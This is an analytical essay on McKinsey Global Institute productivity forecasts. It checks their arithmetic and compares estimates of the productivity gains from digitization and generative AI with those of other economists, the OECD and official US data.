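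The study seems to weaken the diffusion account. In the 2018 and 2023 reports, much of the hoped-for growth depends on ordinary firms adopting what the best already do, but here most of the growth comes from a few companies doing something new. A government that believed the 2025 findings might worry less about getting software into every small business and more about whether an unusual company can grow quickly. However, the sample contains only large firms, so it provides little evidence about small businesses, where digital tools spread slowly and with difficulty, according to Mischke and colleagues.

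MGI's finding that growth in the 2010s was slow and came from a handful of leaders is also consistent with good methods having stopped spreading between companies. The 1990s boom started with a few companies too, but their competitors may have followed them. Running the same count on 1995–2005 would help to test this explanation. If the top 1 percent of firms also produced two-thirds of growth in those years, then productivity growth is normally concentrated and weak diffusion explains little of the slowdown. A much smaller share would mean that the rest of the economy did stop keeping up in the 2010s.

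## Forecasts: what digitization and AI were expected to add

If digital tools were merely slow to spread, most of their benefit was still to come in 2018. MGI estimated that productivity in the seven countries it studied could grow by at least 2 percent a year between 2015 and 2025. It called this figure a potential, meaning the growth possible if companies took up known opportunities, and did not predict that they would.

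The publicity gave that condition less emphasis. Bloomberg's *Productivity Primed to Pick Up in U.S. and Europe, McKinsey Says* (2018) compared the 2 percent with recent growth of about 0.5 percent and suggested that the weak years might be ending. "We are very optimistic," Jaana Remes of MGI told Bloomberg, citing the technologies that companies were developing.

### How MGI reached 2 percent

Remes, Manyika and colleagues added up the potential in the appendix to their 2018 report:

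automation 0.7 + other digital tools 0.7 − overlap 0.2 = 1.2 points from digitization

digitization 1.2 + non-digital improvements 0.8 = 2.0 percent a year

Adjusting for the overlap avoids counting the same gain twice. A warehouse robot, for example, could belong both to automation and to a digital supply chain. The 0.8 is 70 percent of an estimated 1.1 points from non-digital improvements, or 0.77 before rounding. With that figure the total is 1.97, which reaches "at least 2 percent" only when rounded up.

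MGI made its boldest judgement on automation. Estimates of its effect went as high as 3.2 percent a year, and MGI cut this to 0.7. The higher number would have brought the total to 4.5 percent, well above the roughly 3 percent the United States achieved in its boom decade. The cut was sensible, but its size shows how little the underlying research constrained the forecast.

MGI also assumed that workers who lost their jobs to automation would find new ones at 2014 levels of productivity. Suppose 100 people each produce $50 an hour and machines take over the work of ten. If the ten find other jobs worth $50 an hour, total output rises by 10 percent. But Atkins and colleagues report that the lagging service sectors, such as restaurants and healthcare, supplied more than two-thirds of US employment growth after 2005. These sectors account for 37 percent of hours and 24 percent of output, so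 an hour of work in them produces about 65 percent of the national average. If all ten workers moved to jobs like these, output would rise by 6.5 percent instead of 10.

Shifts of this kind have slowed American productivity growth only slightly so far. Mischke and colleagues calculate that productivity would have grown just 0.1 percentage points a year faster between 1997 and 2019 if the mix of sectors had stayed as it was in 1997. But rapid automation could move many more people at once, a possibility that MGI's assumption excludes.

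The potential also depended on the economy recovering from the crisis drag of 0.9 points. MGI treated the drag as reversible, but it may not be, a possibility known as hysteresis.

Remes, Manyika and colleagues warned that digitization might itself weaken demand by increasing inequality and concentrating markets. If automation holds down wages and raises profits, spending may grow more slowly, because rich households save more of their income. A company with few competitors may also see less reason to invest. Digitization would then raise productivity directly while holding it back through weaker demand, but the 2 percent estimate does not subtract this loss.

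### The $10 trillion comparison

The best-known number in the 2023 report, $10 trillion, is the cumulative gap between two growth paths from 2021 to 2030. Atkins and colleagues set one at the long-run rate of 2.2 percent a year and the other at the more recent 1.4 percent. The number shows what faster growth would be worth, but it is not an estimate of technology's effect or of how likely faster growth is.

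The arithmetic is roughly right. American GDP was about $23 trillion in 2021. If hours worked stayed unchanged, it would reach about $28.0 trillion in 2030 at the higher rate and $26.1 trillion at the lower. The difference is $1.9 trillion in 2030 and about $9 trillion in total over the nine years.

Most of the gain comes in the later years because the gap widens every year. If the faster growth had begun in 2025 instead of 2021, the cumulative gain by 2030 would have been only about $3 trillion.

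Atkins and colleagues also express the gain as $15,000 per household. In their chart they label this as additional output per household in 2030, but in the text they call it a cumulative income gain over the whole period. The chart is right, because a gap of $1.9 trillion divided among about 130 million American households is just under $15,000 each, while the cumulative $10 trillion would be about $77,000 each. Extra output is still not the same as extra household income, since some of it goes to company profits and taxes.

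Mischke and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2024. They calculated that returning to growth rates from before the financial crisis would raise GDP per person by 2030, with gains ranging from $1,500 in Japan to $8,000 in the United States.

### AI moves to the centre

In 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute counted AI as one of several digital tools contributing to the 1.2 points it expected from digitization. In a February 2023 report, published less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, Atkins and colleagues wrote mainly about getting more out of technology that companies already had. They mentioned AI alongside bioengineering as a "tantalizing" prospect, and warned that firms might need years to reorganise their work around it.

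That June, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* made the much larger claim that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to global labour productivity growth through 2040. The gain would depend on how quickly companies adopted the technology and whether workers put the time they saved to other productive use. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reported the estimate for the United States as 0.7 percent a year. McKinsey expected about three-quarters of the value to come from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

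By March 2024, AI had become a main reason to hope for faster productivity growth. Mischke and colleagues, citing MGI's 2021 research, wrote that digitization and other technological advances could add 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points a year in advanced economies. They also wrote that early adoption of generative AI could add more than another 0.5 points. This second figure comes from the optimistic end of the 2023 research, which assumes early adoption. The 2024 report does not mention that the same research allowed for an effect as small as 0.1 points.

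Adding the two estimates gives 1.0 to 1.5 points or a little more, compared with 1.2 in 2018. MGI therefore expected about as much from technology as it had six years earlier, even though digitization had disappointed. The 2018 calculation subtracted an overlap, but the 2024 report describes generative AI as an extra boost without showing how much, if at all, it overlaps with the earlier estimate.

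Mischke and colleagues were more careful in their wording than in this addition. They called AI's effect uncertain, noted that people often exaggerate what new technologies will do, and said that the benefits would spread only if better firms took business from weaker ones. They also wrote that telemedicine could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in healthcare, partly by reducing time in waiting rooms. But patients' waiting time doesn't count as hours worked in healthcare, so this part of the benefit would hardly appear in the sector's measured productivity.

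Later publications continue in the same direction. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as expanding the productivity frontier, provided that people learn new skills and companies redesign their work. A month later, the headline of a Fortune commentary, *The world is awash in wealth but starved for productivity* (Mischke, White and Anderson, 2025), included the line "We need AI to come through", which is a statement of how much depends on AI rather than a forecast of how much it will deliver.

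McKinsey's October 2026 estimate shows how much such figures depend on the assumed cost of AI. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026), the firm valued cost-effective AI use in selected workplace tasks at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. When it raised the assumed cost by 30 percent, the value fell by about a third, to $1.67 trillion. Both figures are dollar values rather than growth rates, so they can't simply replace the percentages from 2023.

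### Why economists disagree about AI's contribution

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of the productivity gains from AI. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will improve by the average cost saving on those tasks. He took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4 percent, total factor productivity would rise by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

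In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and arrived at a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his estimate. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the difference to the inputs. The formula multiplies them, so moderate disagreements produce a very large gap. For example, doubling Acemoglu's figures for the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those in which using AI is profitable, and the average saving would make the result eight times as large.

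The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, emphasises the speed of AI adoption. *AI and Future Growth* (2026), a post by the economist Timothy Taylor on his blog Conversable Economist, describes the OECD's estimates for seven economies under slow, medium and fast adoption. In an earlier OECD paper on the G7, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain. They expected gains up to 50 percent smaller in several other G7 countries.

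The Canadian bank BMO cites two more estimates in a note. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 points to labour productivity growth, then lowered this to 1.0–1.2 points in early 2026. BMO points out that Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, and the same caution applies to McKinsey.

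TFP estimates look smaller than labour productivity estimates partly because they leave out the investment that better technology encourages. If capital's share of income is one third, growth accounting implies that the long-run gain in labour productivity is 1.5 times the TFP gain.

| Estimate | Points a year, as published | Approximate effect on labour productivity growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, United States | Under 0.07, TFP | 0.1 |
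| Congressional Budget Office, United States | 0.1, TFP | 0.15 |
| McKinsey (2023), world | 0.1 to 0.6, labour productivity | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| OECD (2025), United States and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3, labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68, TFP | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, United States, revised | 1.0 to 1.2, labour productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 |

McKinsey's range is less extreme than its reputation suggests. At the low end it agrees with Acemoglu, and at the high end it falls well short of Aghion and Bunel. (It also runs to 2040, while most of the others cover about ten years.)

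The main disagreement is about how much work AI can take over profitably, and how soon. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox*, an article on Britain, cites MGI's 2023 estimate that existing technology could in principle automate 60 to 70 percent of all hours worked. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent counts only tasks in which he expects AI to be profitable within a decade. Both numbers could be correct, since automating a task can cost more than it saves. But 4.6 percent is probably too low now, because Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with early AI tools, and newer agents can do much longer tasks. His formula also focuses on savings in existing tasks and gives little weight to new products or faster scientific research.

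A large time saving on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in total output. Suppose coding is a third of the work of releasing a program, and design, testing and review make up the rest. If AI makes coding three times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 78 percent as long, and the same team can release only 29 percent more programs.

Any forecast that starts from individual tasks can overstate the productivity gain from AI. If AI speeds up coding but the remaining steps, such as testing and review, become a bottleneck, the gain is smaller than the time saved on coding suggests. The gain could grow later if AI also speeds up those steps, or if companies reorganise the whole process.

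### Growth since 2015

Productivity growth fell well short of the potential estimated in 2018. According to Mischke and colleagues, it averaged 1.0 percent a year in the advanced economies in 2016–22, with 1.2 percent in North America and 0.5 percent in Western Europe, which includes six of MGI's original seven countries. To average 2 percent for 2015–25, growth would have had to exceed 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

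The shortfall alone doesn't show which assumption failed. By MGI's arithmetic, productivity growth would have been 0.8 percent if digitization had added nothing and the other assumptions had held, and 1.1 percent if digitization had added as much as expected but the drag from the financial crisis had remained. Actual growth in the advanced economies was between these two figures.

American productivity has recently grown much faster. *Productivity Ebbs and Flows with Technology Cycles* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives average growth of 1.5 percent for 2007–19 and growth of 2.4 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the following year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, just below the higher rate of 2.2 percent in the $10 trillion comparison.

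Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher number, but it is an annualised rate, or what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity rose by about 0.9 percent in the quarter itself. To fit the 2.1 percent for the full year, growth in the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6 percent at an annual rate. In manufacturing, the third-quarter rate was only 0.3 percent.

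Other countries have not improved as much. In *Pro-productivity policies in the US*, Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) contrast faster American growth with a global slowdown. Bradley, White and Mischke (2024), writing in Fortune, attribute Europe's lag partly to fragmented markets, which keep European firms too small to invest boldly in technology. McKinsey finds that most British businesses are neither using AI to raise productivity nor planning to. The United States has recently reached productivity growth of about 2 percent, but MGI's estimate of potential growth was for a group of mainly European countries.

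The recent pickup in American productivity growth began too early for generative AI to explain much of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity growth so far. They also find that adoption is growing quickly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

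This counts against AI as the cause, but not necessarily against digitization. Older software and pandemic-era online habits also predate generative AI, so some of the gains that MGI expected in 2018 may have arrived late. MUFG similarly credits American investment in digitization, automation and other technologies. Another possible cause is the surge in new businesses that began in 2020, which Mischke and colleagues report continued through 2023. None of this evidence separates the contribution of digital tools from that of other changes after the pandemic.

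Company surveys also suggest that AI's measurable effect is still small. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* cites a PwC survey in which 56 percent of 4,454 chief executives said they had got nothing from their AI investments. It also cites research by the software company Workday, which found that checking and correcting AI's work took 37 to 40 percent of the time it supposedly saved. Chief executives may not know what their staff gain from AI, but their answers fit the small national effect Carollo and colleagues describe.

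Weak hiring is a less flattering explanation for the American productivity figures. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that output grew by 2.2 percent in 2025 while employment grew by only 0.1 percent. Output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so new technology is not needed to explain the gap. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1990s, above its usual 3 percent, whereas the productivity spikes after the 2001 and 2008 recessions came without such rapid output growth.

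The comparison with the 1990s is useful but inconclusive. Output growth is roughly growth in hours plus growth in productivity, so an economy with almost no growth in hours can have rapid technical progress and still expand by only 2 percent. Whether the productivity gains last depends on why companies are hiring so few people. If AI lets them produce more with the same staff, productivity should keep growing when hiring recovers. But much of the gain should disappear if companies are nervous about demand and are working their existing staff harder.
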